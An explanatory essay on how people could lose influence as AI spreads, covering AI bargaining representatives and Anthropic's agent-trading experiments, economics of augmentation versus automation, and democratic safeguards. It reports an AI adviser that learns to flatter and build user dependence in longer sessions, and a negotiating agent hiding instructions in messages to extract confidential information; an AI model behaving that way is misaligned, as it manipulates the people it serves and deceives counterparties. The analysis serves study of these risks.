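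*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes that engineers know how to build AI that shuts down when asked, and describes eight ways people could still permanently lose their influence. In one scenario, organisations that ever use the off switch lose out to those that never do, so nobody dares to use it. In another, society depends on the systems so heavily that turning them off would be catastrophic. Owners might also give up the switch voluntarily, because they have come to believe the AI has rights or fear that someone will trick them into using it. GideonF wrote the piece on a training programme, with Kulveit and several of his co-authors as mentors.

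These scenarios come with no estimate of how likely they are, and an off switch is much less than what Wentworth has in mind. But the point about competition applies to both. If the insurer's directors are cautious, an AI that is a perfect extension of them will be cautious too, and a less careful rival may take their customers.

### Companies and governments would have representatives too

Kulveit wants people to have AI representatives, as the original paper on gradual disempowerment recommends, but he expects them to help only a little because companies and states also act strategically. For the sake of argument, he supposes that people hold 60 per cent of the agency in the world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If people alone had representatives, their share would grow. But companies and states are paying for much of the AI, so they would probably get representatives too.

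Once people, companies and states all have AI representatives, the relative strength of those representatives matters. Suppose people start with 60 units of agency, and companies and states with 20 each. If representatives make people three times as effective and companies and states nine times as effective, each group ends up with 180 units. People can do three times as much as before, but their share of the total has dropped from 60 per cent to a third.

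People already face companies with better lawyers, but Kulveit thinks AI would increase the companies' advantage. Companies now rely on human brains, just as their opponents do. A customer who sues an insurer faces, at most, the cleverest person working on the case, and may be cleverer. Companies also lose information between departments and struggle to get thousands of employees to work toward the same goal. AI would remove much of that handicap. The insurer could run its best model with as much computing power as the case was worth, while the customer's AI representative ran on a cheap one.

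Even if every representative were limited to the same strength, the insurer could still coordinate better than its customers. Its thousand AIs would share everything they knew and work towards one goal, while a thousand customers' representatives would serve clients who wanted different things, some of whom would accept a private settlement. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

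Defenders answer that loyal AIs could negotiate with one another much better than people do, at least for clients who share values, so companies would not be the only ones to coordinate well. For example, AI tools could help workers bargain as a group. One reader of Kulveit's argument proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful AI and have all the AIs debate in a parliament with fixed rules. That would deal with inequality between citizens, but it depends on the state even more than Kulveit's solution does.

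### What happened when AI agents traded for people

Kulveit's research group tried to study how AIs of unequal strength bargain, but had to give up most of the work for lack of funding. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a small experiment on the same question.

In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded on the office messaging system, where they wrote listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without checking with the people they represented. Afterwards the participants exchanged the goods in person, and one received the same model of snowboard they already owned.

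The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants weren't told about the difference, or which market would count, until they had filled in a survey. The market that counted was one of the all-Opus ones, where agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

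The table shows how people with Opus did compared with people with Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
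| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth 12 or 13 per cent on each trade. Sometimes it was worth much more. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was. The participants' instructions made much less difference. Sellers who told their agent to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Hard bargaining did not help buyers either.

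People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Anthropic warns that people on the losing side of such a gap may not realise it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could mean that they had no preference or that most people prefer the better agent. Many may not have cared about two or three dollars. On the other hand, these participants could compare results from all four markets. Someone selling a bicycle in real life sees only one result, and would find it harder to tell that a better agent could have got $27 more.

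Because participants were assigned their models at random, the experiment is good evidence that the stronger model caused the better deals, at least among these people. They were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and everyone had the same budget. No company was trying to profit from them, and both models came from the same developer. A real insurer's advantage over a customer could be far larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku. The market also didn't involve votes, laws or wages, so it can't be used to judge whether representatives would protect people's political power.

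Later experiments have found similar gaps. In September Anthropic had 201 employees in six offices swap books through agents. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that telling an agent to be ruthless improved its results by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching from Haiku to Opus improved them six times as much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between companies in a supply chain. With the weakest group of models, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 16.5 or 22.4 per cent of agreed deals, depending on whether delay was costly, compared with none for the best models.

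According to Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the book market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly. After chatting with their clients for five minutes, agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the client's order of preference, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and rent. According to Realtid, warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes one agent that hid instructions in its messages to try to trick its opponent into revealing confidential information. Vaccaro thinks agents could give expert help to people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, or could widen the gap between rich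 and poor if the best agents go mostly to the rich.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It argues that neither is likely to be easy. Credentials might work for selling second-hand bicycles, where a seller can choose among buyers, but someone with an insurance claim has to deal with their own insurer. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users, which would be a gain even if agents were unequal. Anthropic's researchers suggest certifying agents, much as brokers have to pass an exam, and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

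### People with nothing to bargain with

A reader of Greenblatt's post asked what an AI representative could do for a manual worker whom robots outperform at everything. Such a worker has no labour to sell and probably few savings. Even an excellent negotiator cannot get much for a client with nothing to offer or withhold, and strategy stealing only preserves the share that someone starts with.

The same reader saw a problem of timing. While AI is weak enough that its users' skill still matters, a busy person with a chatbot will lose to a corporate legal team with the same chatbot. By the time AI is so good that skill no longer matters, most people will already be unnecessary. Somebody would also have to build representatives for billions of people and pay for their computing. A government that did this could demand that every representative put the law before its client, which would seem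 reasonable, but the government could then change the law.

Another reader objected that the powerful are not a single group. President Trump's circle and the technology investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible had little influence a few years ago, and even now they need other people's support to pass a law. If many competing groups have strong AI, some will want to protect the representatives and others to corrupt them. This makes a quiet takeover of the system less likely, although groups that disagree about most things might still agree that they don't want to pay for the representatives.

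People would do better to bargain early, while employers still need them. After a claims handler loses their job, an AI representative can still help them vote, sue and claim benefits, but these depend on working courts and elections. Representatives therefore seem much more useful for keeping power than for getting it back, and people would need them very soon.

### When the adviser changes its user

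All of this assumes that the representative leaves its client as independent as before. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models mathematically what happens when taking advice becomes a habit. The adviser can only talk, and the user is always free to ignore it.

The key quantity is influence, written ε, which is the fraction of the user's actions that follow the advice. At ε = 0.3, the user does what the adviser recommends three times out of ten and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Influence changes from one exchange to the next:

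next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, influence rises from 0 to 0.1 after one message, 0.19 after two, 0.27 after three and about 0.65 after ten.

Oberman defines a disempowerment index at time *t* as

Dis*ₜ* = *A*(*x*₀) − E[*V**ₜ*].

*A*(*x*₀) is the most that the user could have achieved alone from their starting situation, *x*₀. *V**ₜ* is what they can achieve from time *t* onwards, given their situation by then, how far they rely on the adviser and what it actually recommends. E stands for the average over everything that might have happened in between. The user's original goals are the standard throughout. The index is also equal to the sum of two losses minus a credit:

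- worse circumstances, meaning how much less the user could now achieve alone than at the start
- a lost guarantee, meaning the difference between what the user could now achieve alone and what they could be sure of if the adviser turned against them
- a credit for how much better the adviser actually treats the user than that worst case.

Suppose a claims handler goes to every union meeting and values each one at 1 and an evening at home at 0. The table shows the index per meeting once an adviser's influence reaches 0.3. In the last row, the union has lost members because of earlier advice, so each meeting is worth only 0.8.

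| What the adviser recommends | Worse circumstances | Lost guarantee | Credit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Going to the meeting | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Staying at home, with a weaker union | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the second row, where the adviser means well, the handler still goes to every meeting and the index is zero. But the adviser's kindness "does not restore the guarantee", Oberman writes. If the adviser changes, for instance because another company buys it, the handler can be sure of attending only seven meetings out of ten.

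An adviser could have a reason to build reliance without wanting power, if its training rewards approval and people who rely on it approve of it more. Suppose a flattering but slightly less useful message in the first exchange of a session loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval, but adds 0.01 to every later exchange, and each exchange counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. The later gains add up to about 0.097 in a session of 15 exchanges, which is less than the loss, and about 0.102 in a session of 16, which is more. The same training would therefore make the adviser straightforward in short sessions and manipulative in slightly longer ones.

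This makes a safety check on the first day almost worthless, because the user's reliance that day doesn't show how far it will grow. A fixed cap on influence would limit how much of the guarantee is lost. Wiping the adviser's memory every 15 exchanges would remove the incentive to flatter in this example. Neither would bring back the union's members, and both would make the adviser less useful. This is a particular problem for AI representatives. The book market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their clients, and the obvious remedy is long acquaintance, which also makes dependence profitable.

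The model is not based on data, though studies of real chatbot conversations have begun to look for this kind of dependence. It also leaves out users who take advice, think about it and come up with a better plan of their own, which is much of what supporters of AI representatives hope for. Losing a guarantee is not always bad, since people who trust a good doctor lose one too. In other ways the model may be too optimistic, because it ignores that what users want can change and that skills they stop practising can fade.

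Greenblatt's interoperability rule might weaken the incentive to make users dependent, because a provider that expects to lose its users within 15 exchanges has no reason to give up approval to do so. But providers competing for users might also try to outdo each other in flattering them, and a user who has stopped checking one adviser's suggestions may not start checking the next one's. Oberman would prefer a limit set by an institution outside the conversation, which the conversation cannot change, though the people running that institution would probably have AI advisers too.

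## Can AI be built to work with people instead of replacing them?

An AI representative can do little for a worker whom no employer needs. Another response is to keep workers needed by building AI that makes their work more valuable (augmentation) before AI that does the work without them (automation). Claims handlers, for example, would then keep some of the influence their jobs give them.

### Choosing what comes first

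Unlike a pause, which slows advanced AI as a whole, differential technology development changes the order in which technologies arrive. Climate policy already does this by bringing low-emission technologies forward. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI and synthetic biology. Funders and regulators would delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that defend against it, make a risky technology safer or offer a less risky substitute.

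This approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can affect when it arrives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), a later version of this work, concludes that both are sometimes possible. Automating AI research could make the approach harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that some kinds of progress may speed up more than others, so dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them.

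The order in which AI tools arrive could matter a lot to the claims handlers. Suppose an AI that settles claims alone is three years away, and one that helps handlers do something new, such as advising customers on flood protection, is five years away. The company will have replaced the handlers before the helpful tool arrives. If extra funding brings that tool forward to next year, the company will need the handlers more than before for two years, and they can use that time to bargain.

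### Avert, diffuse and democratise

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based a programme on this idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect automation to replace workers from the bottom of companies to the top, until even the most talented people are unnecessary.

Drago and Laine would first avert catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and rogue AI. They fear that a disaster, or even the threat of one, would lead governments to put advanced AI in the hands of a few people, who would then control most of the economy. They want defences that make this centralisation unnecessary. For example, companies that make DNA to order would screen orders for dangerous viruses, cities would test wastewater for new infections, and AI would rewrite old, insecure software. This part of the programme depends on the defences being good enough, and on governments then not centralising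 AI anyway.

It draws on defensive acceleration, or d/acc, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that defence and decentralisation support each other. When attack is easy, people need a protector, who may then stay in power for good, whereas easy defence lets communities protect themselves without giving anyone that power. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, because buildings filter their air and 60 per cent of people follow simple precautions when a pocket device detects the virus.

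*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this approach, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and a single gap could be disastrous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a narrower version for computer security, in which AI companies give defenders better access to their models, for instance by reserving computing power for them. This seems more achievable, but it is not very decentralised, because AI companies would decide who counts as a defender.

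The objection Buterin found most convincing is that superintelligence may be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defences. Buterin's first answer is legal liability, especially for users, which would encourage companies to build AI that stays under its user's control. If that weren't enough, industrial AI chips could be required to get weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. So defensive acceleration may also need a way to pause AI.

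The second part of Drago and Laine's programme is to diffuse AI widely, which is meant to keep people such as claims handlers employed. The measures above would not do this. At first, developers would concentrate on tools that people direct, and make it easy for small businesses to train models on their own knowledge. Later, as labour lost its value, people would increasingly live from owning and directing AI, much as a chief executive can run a company whose staff are better at every task. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

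For diffusion to work, people working with AI have to outperform AI alone for years, and developers have to be able to extend that period. People also have to use that time to gain wealth and power that will last after it ends. Drago and Laine don't claim that augmentation is a permanent solution.

The final part is to democratise institutions, for example by using AI to show politicians in detail what voters want. This assumes that voters can still win reforms, which is easier while the economy needs people.

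### When does better AI raise a wage?

Much of the economic case for augmentation comes from *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson argues that building machines that imitate people makes those people replaceable, and could leave them stuck without the power to improve their position. Owners have had to share power with the people who know how things work, because no single brain can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business. Once that knowledge is in a machine, an owner can buy it instead.

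Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If robots had automated all work in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free time and more of what they already had, such as clay pots and bloodletting, but no modern medicine.

A better AI can raise or lower the same person's pay. Suppose an insurance claims handler spends 72 minutes on the paperwork for each claim and 24 minutes talking to the customer and deciding what to pay. The handler can then settle five claims in an eight-hour day. If an AI takes over the paperwork for $1 a claim, the handler can settle 20 a day. The table shows the most an insurer could pay the handler without losing money.

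| What the AI does | Value of settling a claim | Claims per handler per day | Highest possible daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 5 | $250 |
| Paperwork | $50 | 20 | $980 |
| Paperwork, after competition cuts prices | $12 | 20 | $220 |
| Paperwork, and the handler's part for another $2 | $12 | 20 | $40 |

In the second row, the handler's time is the bottleneck, so it becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. In the third, insurers pass the savings on to customers, and the handler could end up earning less. In the last, no insurer will pay a person more than the $2 per claim that the AI costs, so if that cost halves, the most a handler can earn per claim also halves.

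Even in the second row, only the handlers who keep their jobs benefit. Unless the number of claims grows, the insurer needs 500 handlers instead of 2,000, and the other 1,500 will compete for those jobs and push pay down.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which each task affects the value of the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook, who has to follow the whole recipe. In such jobs, partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and the usual forecasts, which add up the tasks AI can do, exaggerate job losses. But Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may have to automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. A worker's pay could therefore rise for years and then collapse, so good wages would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

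Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Wages there approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. These wages aren't necessarily low. If the computing power that could replace a claims handler would earn $500 a day helping to develop fusion energy, nobody would use it to settle claims for less, so the handler could earn almost $500 a day. Some jobs might never be automated because they matter too little for growth. The paper suggests that computing power may instead go to problems such as fusion and asteroid defence, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

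Keeping a job for that reason would not give people much influence, because in Restrepo's model machines do all the essential work. Labour's share of income also falls towards zero, even if wages do not. For example, if people earn $30 trillion a year and computing power generates $10 trillion, labour's share is 75 per cent. If income from computing power then grew a hundredfold, labour's share would fall to about 3 per cent, leaving people relatively disempowered even though their earnings had stayed the same.

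### Steering companies towards augmentation

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types of technology, and only the one that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
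|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Makes machines better at existing tasks | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cables | Down | Down |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Up or down |
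| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks need skilled installers | Up | Up |

One thought experiment compares three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane, so airlines stop paying for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose and repair harder faults, though experienced mechanics may face more competition from beginners who use it. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to displace.

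New kinds of work have been a major source of jobs in the past. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Fibre-optic cable, for example, created installation jobs that the technology itself could not learn to do. But an AI might learn a new task as quickly as a person, and then the task would protect workers only briefly.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI, partly because replacing expertise looks more profitable and partly because many AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that surpass people at everything. The remedies they suggest include changing taxes that favour investment in machines, steering public money in health care and education towards tools that help staff, and protecting workers' expertise from being copied.

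In a reply to the paper, the economist Joshua Gans, who also co-wrote *O-Ring Automation*, doubts that anybody knows what pro-worker AI is. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) similarly calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested, and asks why critics don't instead question who gets the wealth from automation. The distinction is hard to apply to the insurer's paperwork tool, which augments 500 handlers and replaces 1,500. A subsidy for "augmentation" could easily pay for it. Policymakers would do better to ask whether a tool increases the demand for skilled people overall, although that is hard to know in advance.

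Some researchers would start by changing how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks test AI models working alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", which score people and AI working together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* and suggest a first experiment. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems in open-source software: a programmer alone, an AI alone, both working together live, and both working at different times. It would also test whether the programmers' own skills had improved by the end.

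Involving people makes tests slow and expensive, so the proposal is to use simulated users for early checks and real ones mainly when a system is close to release. Support is growing for judging AI by how well it works with people. In August 2026 an article in *Science* proposed partnership as one of three standards for judging AI, according to CHIA (2026), a Cambridge research centre. But in July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt is a fellow, was still preparing its own centaur evaluations, which test people and AI together.

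Better tests could lead developers to build AI that asks useful questions and admits uncertainty, but employers will still buy whatever costs less. The tests could even speed up replacement. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues want researchers to publish records of people working with AI, and a record of a programmer correcting an AI's mistakes is also good training data for an AI that doesn't need the programmer.

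### Will people keep adding something?

Drago and Laine think AI can be built to work with people, mainly because of an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek that central planners could never collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is local, and some is hard to put into words. A claims handler may know that one garage always inflates its estimates, or sense that a widow has claimed too little because she is embarrassed to ask. If such knowledge stays with people, companies will need them, and people could use it to train their own AI.

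Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubts that local data matters much. One commenter adds that most people don't have personal data that would make an AI much better at their work, beyond what they could tell it. Hayek's argument shows only that decisions should be made close to the facts, and an AI could make them there. An AI that handles the insurer's calls in one town for a year will learn about the garage too, and it will learn faster if handlers correct its mistakes. Local knowledge therefore protects people best where they can keep it to themselves, but employers have good reason to record it.

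Greenblatt objects more broadly to trying to make people with AI more competitive. Companies already have huge incentives to do this, so extra effort adds little. The extra effort may not prolong the period in which people are useful, because successful tools also speed up AI development. Drago and Laine praised Cursor, a popular coding tool, for keeping the programmer in charge, but Greenblatt doesn't think it helps with this problem.

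Laine replied that the race to build autonomous AI is perhaps half due to culture, and that different beliefs in the leading companies could have led to a different kind of AI. He thinks computers would be much harder to use today if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another commenter answered that automation accounts for perhaps over 99 per cent of the total value, so competition will favour it over assistance whatever developers believe. Both could be right at different times. Culture can influence which products companies build as long as assistance and automation earn similar profits, but it will matter much less if automation earns a hundred times more.

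Experiments on human–AI teams give limited support to the assumption. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled such experiments and found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that discusses those results, describes a pattern in which teams fail at judgement and succeed at creation. In an example it gives from psychology, researchers had an AI model that predicted people's choices well but was hard to understand. They improved their own theory using choices that the model predicted correctly and the theory did not. The new theory predicted as well as the model, and people could understand it.

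Kulveit, Leech and colleagues report mixed results from further studies. In a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues, people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. Chen and Chan found that year that AI feedback helped non-experts write nearly as well as experts, but that experts did worse when AI wrote the first draft. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when it will fail.

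These studies, too, used older models. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will often be a better collaborator than a replacement because automation has to be almost flawless, while a helpful tool can make mistakes. This is a good argument about unreliable AI, but it gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. An insurer also has reason to replace its claims handlers with a flawed AI if the AI's mistakes cost less than the handlers' wages and mistakes combined.

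Usage figures also leave the question open. Anthropic's Economic Index classified 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting people in early 2026, up from 47 per cent in 2025. Many people still work with the company's AI instead of handing everything over to it, but the figures don't measure whether the AI would have done worse alone.

*CentaurEval* (2025) tests teams of people and AI on programming tasks that its designers chose because such teams do better than either alone, so success on these tasks can't show how often people are useful in ordinary work. But if the designers find it harder each year to think of such tasks, that would be evidence that the period of useful teamwork is ending.

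### Changing people instead

If AI keeps improving, people might try to keep up by improving themselves. The simplest way is to learn to use AI critically. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a course that teaches adults when to accept an AI's answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. The course deliberately lets them experience AI failures, because Komissarov thinks warnings alone don't work.

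The idea comes from inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to weak forms of manipulation helps people resist stronger ones. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues reported showing 90-second videos about manipulation to about 5.4 million YouTube users, at roughly 5 cents a view. Viewers became better at recognising manipulation. At that price, reaching ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would cost about $40 million. But Komissarov suspects people need much longer practice to resist misleading AI, and has only informal observations from teaching to support the course.

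Training in how to use AI is available now, and governments could offer it to everyone. It may protect people's judgement when they vote or take advice. But lessons about one model's mistakes go out of date quickly, and a worker who uses AI expertly can still lose their job to it.

Brain–computer interfaces, which let people control computers with brain signals, are a more ambitious approach. Buterin hopes they will eventually help make superintelligence a close combination of people and machines. Drago and Laine want them to help people direct AI faster. So far, implants have mainly let people with paralysis type, speak or move a cursor in clinical trials. Medical trials take years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

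A faster connection between brain and computer would not make people think faster. If a reviewer needs three minutes to understand a claim and 20 seconds to enter a decision, making entry instant would save only a tenth of the time. Access would probably be unequal, since patients would come first, followed by people who could pay or whose employers paid. Drago and Laine prefer devices that don't need surgery, which would make them easier to adopt, but they acknowledge that governments might use the technology to read people's minds.

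An emulated mind would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has made one. In 2024 scientists finished mapping the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. If the size of the largest brain they could map doubled every year, they would reach a human brain in about 19 years, and they would still have to turn the map into a working simulation.

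Greenblatt thinks emulated minds and advanced interfaces might help with misaligned AI, but otherwise expects them to be less useful than loyal AI representatives. Emulation could also make the economic problem worse. If a company could copy its best claims handler 10,000 times, human handlers' pay would fall to the cost of running a copy. The copies would depend on the company even more than the human handlers did, because it could switch them off.

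## Can laws and democratic institutions protect people whose labour is no longer needed?

Kulveit thinks people need a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens, and most democracies already claim to be one. They hold elections and divide power among parliaments, courts and governments so that each can stop the others. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubted that these checks and balances would survive large amounts of AI labour. They developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed. Launching a coup also required help from many people, and AI could remove both limits.

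### Why would officials listen?

A vote takes effect through the people who act on it. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, judges can rule against the president, officials can stop carrying out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Likewise, a former claims handler who sues the benefits agency over a missing payment needs a judge to hear the case and agency staff to obey the ruling. Explicit influence, such as voting or suing, therefore depends partly on the implicit influence of the people who work for the state.

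Governments also granted many rights when they needed something from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for work, taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies, and became democracies about two generations later. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

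But 18-year-olds in the United States kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973. Rights can outlast the need that produced them, perhaps because people come to believe in those rights. Hadshar accepts that such beliefs matter but would not rely on them. Most of the world's people do not live in democracies, and rich countries spend very little on the poor abroad. Beliefs could also change quickly once AI produces most of what people read.

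Hadshar worries that voting will stop mattering in the United States, but doesn't expect the country to abolish it. In one scenario, political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who can offer the most generous payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Later, a government could cancel an election at little risk to itself, since people without jobs could not strike and an automated army would not refuse orders.

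Institutional reforms have to give officials a reason to comply that does not depend on needing people's work. An official might comply for fear of losing office, losing in court, or being blocked by another institution with its own power.

### Faster and more representative decisions

Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that governments should speed up courts and legislatures. They fear that a president or prime minister with good AI could act too quickly for anyone else to keep up. For example, a benefits agency might recalculate a million payments overnight under a rule that a court strikes down 18 months later, after some claimants have lost their homes. Hadshar would like judges, legislators and investigative journalists to have very good AI too, so that the government does not have an advantage over those who check it. This is one of the more practical proposals because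 it needs no treaty or new constitution. It would help less if everyone bought AI from the same company, since the minister's AI and the judge's AI might then make the same mistakes.

Some delays, such as those created by second chambers and waiting periods, are useful because they give citizens time to notice what a government is doing. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people should keep deliberating over the most important decisions, even if this is inefficient, because they will lose the ability if they stop practising. Courts could still use AI to review government decisions quickly while other processes, such as changing election law, stayed slow.

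Other reformers want more citizens to take part in political decisions through citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens without filtering them, but his government later weakened or dropped many. Most assemblies can only advise, so they protect people only if a law obliges the government to act on their proposals or put them to a vote.

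Assemblies also leave nearly everyone out. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between broad participation, political equality and careful deliberation. Elections achieve participation and equality, while assemblies achieve equality and deliberation. Online forums are open to everyone and allow discussion, but well-organised groups can dominate them.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, was an early attempt to ease this trilemma with AI. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

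1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winners.
5. Members vote and write criticisms, and the machine revises the statement.

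In the original trial, published in 2024, just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI also worked faster, taking seconds rather than minutes, and groups ended up less divided. The researchers then ran a virtual assembly with a representative sample of the British public, which met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that this assembly left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually have. The trial is good evidence that AI can draft a compromise, but it did not test whether AI helps people understand a difficult issue, and no government had to act on the results.

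Later projects involved more people. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's suggestions online, and Google's AI helped summarise the results. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI can combine thousands of opinions but participants still have to find the time to read and write, so it explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would no longer hear each other's reasons, and hearing them is much of the point of an assembly.

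The operator of an AI mediator could also influence the outcome by choosing the rule for combining opinions. For example, nine citizens might rate two statements about benefits out of 10. Six give the first statement 8 and three give it 1, while everyone gives the second statement 5. The first wins if the rule is to pick the highest average, because its average is about 5.7. The second wins if the rule is to please the least satisfied person as much as possible. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in an explicit rule, because people can inspect it and choose a different one. They also want tools for checking that the models predict everyone's views fairly, which is harder to see from outside.

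Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim for it. This matters for former claims handlers, who may need to win an argument with the owners of AI companies more than they need a statement both sides can accept.

### Tools for forecasting and agreement

Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools that help people forecast changes and agree on how to respond. One example is a conditional prediction market, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Suppose a contract pays $1 if labour's share of national income is above 50 per cent in 2035, but refunds the buyer if a proposed law fails. A second contract makes the same bet but refunds the buyer if the law passes. If the first costs 60 cents and the second 45, traders think labour's share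 is 15 percentage points more likely to stay above half if the law passes than if it fails. This difference doesn't prove that the law would help, because the law might pass only if workers were already strong. But it would give voters a warning that is independent of companies with something to sell.

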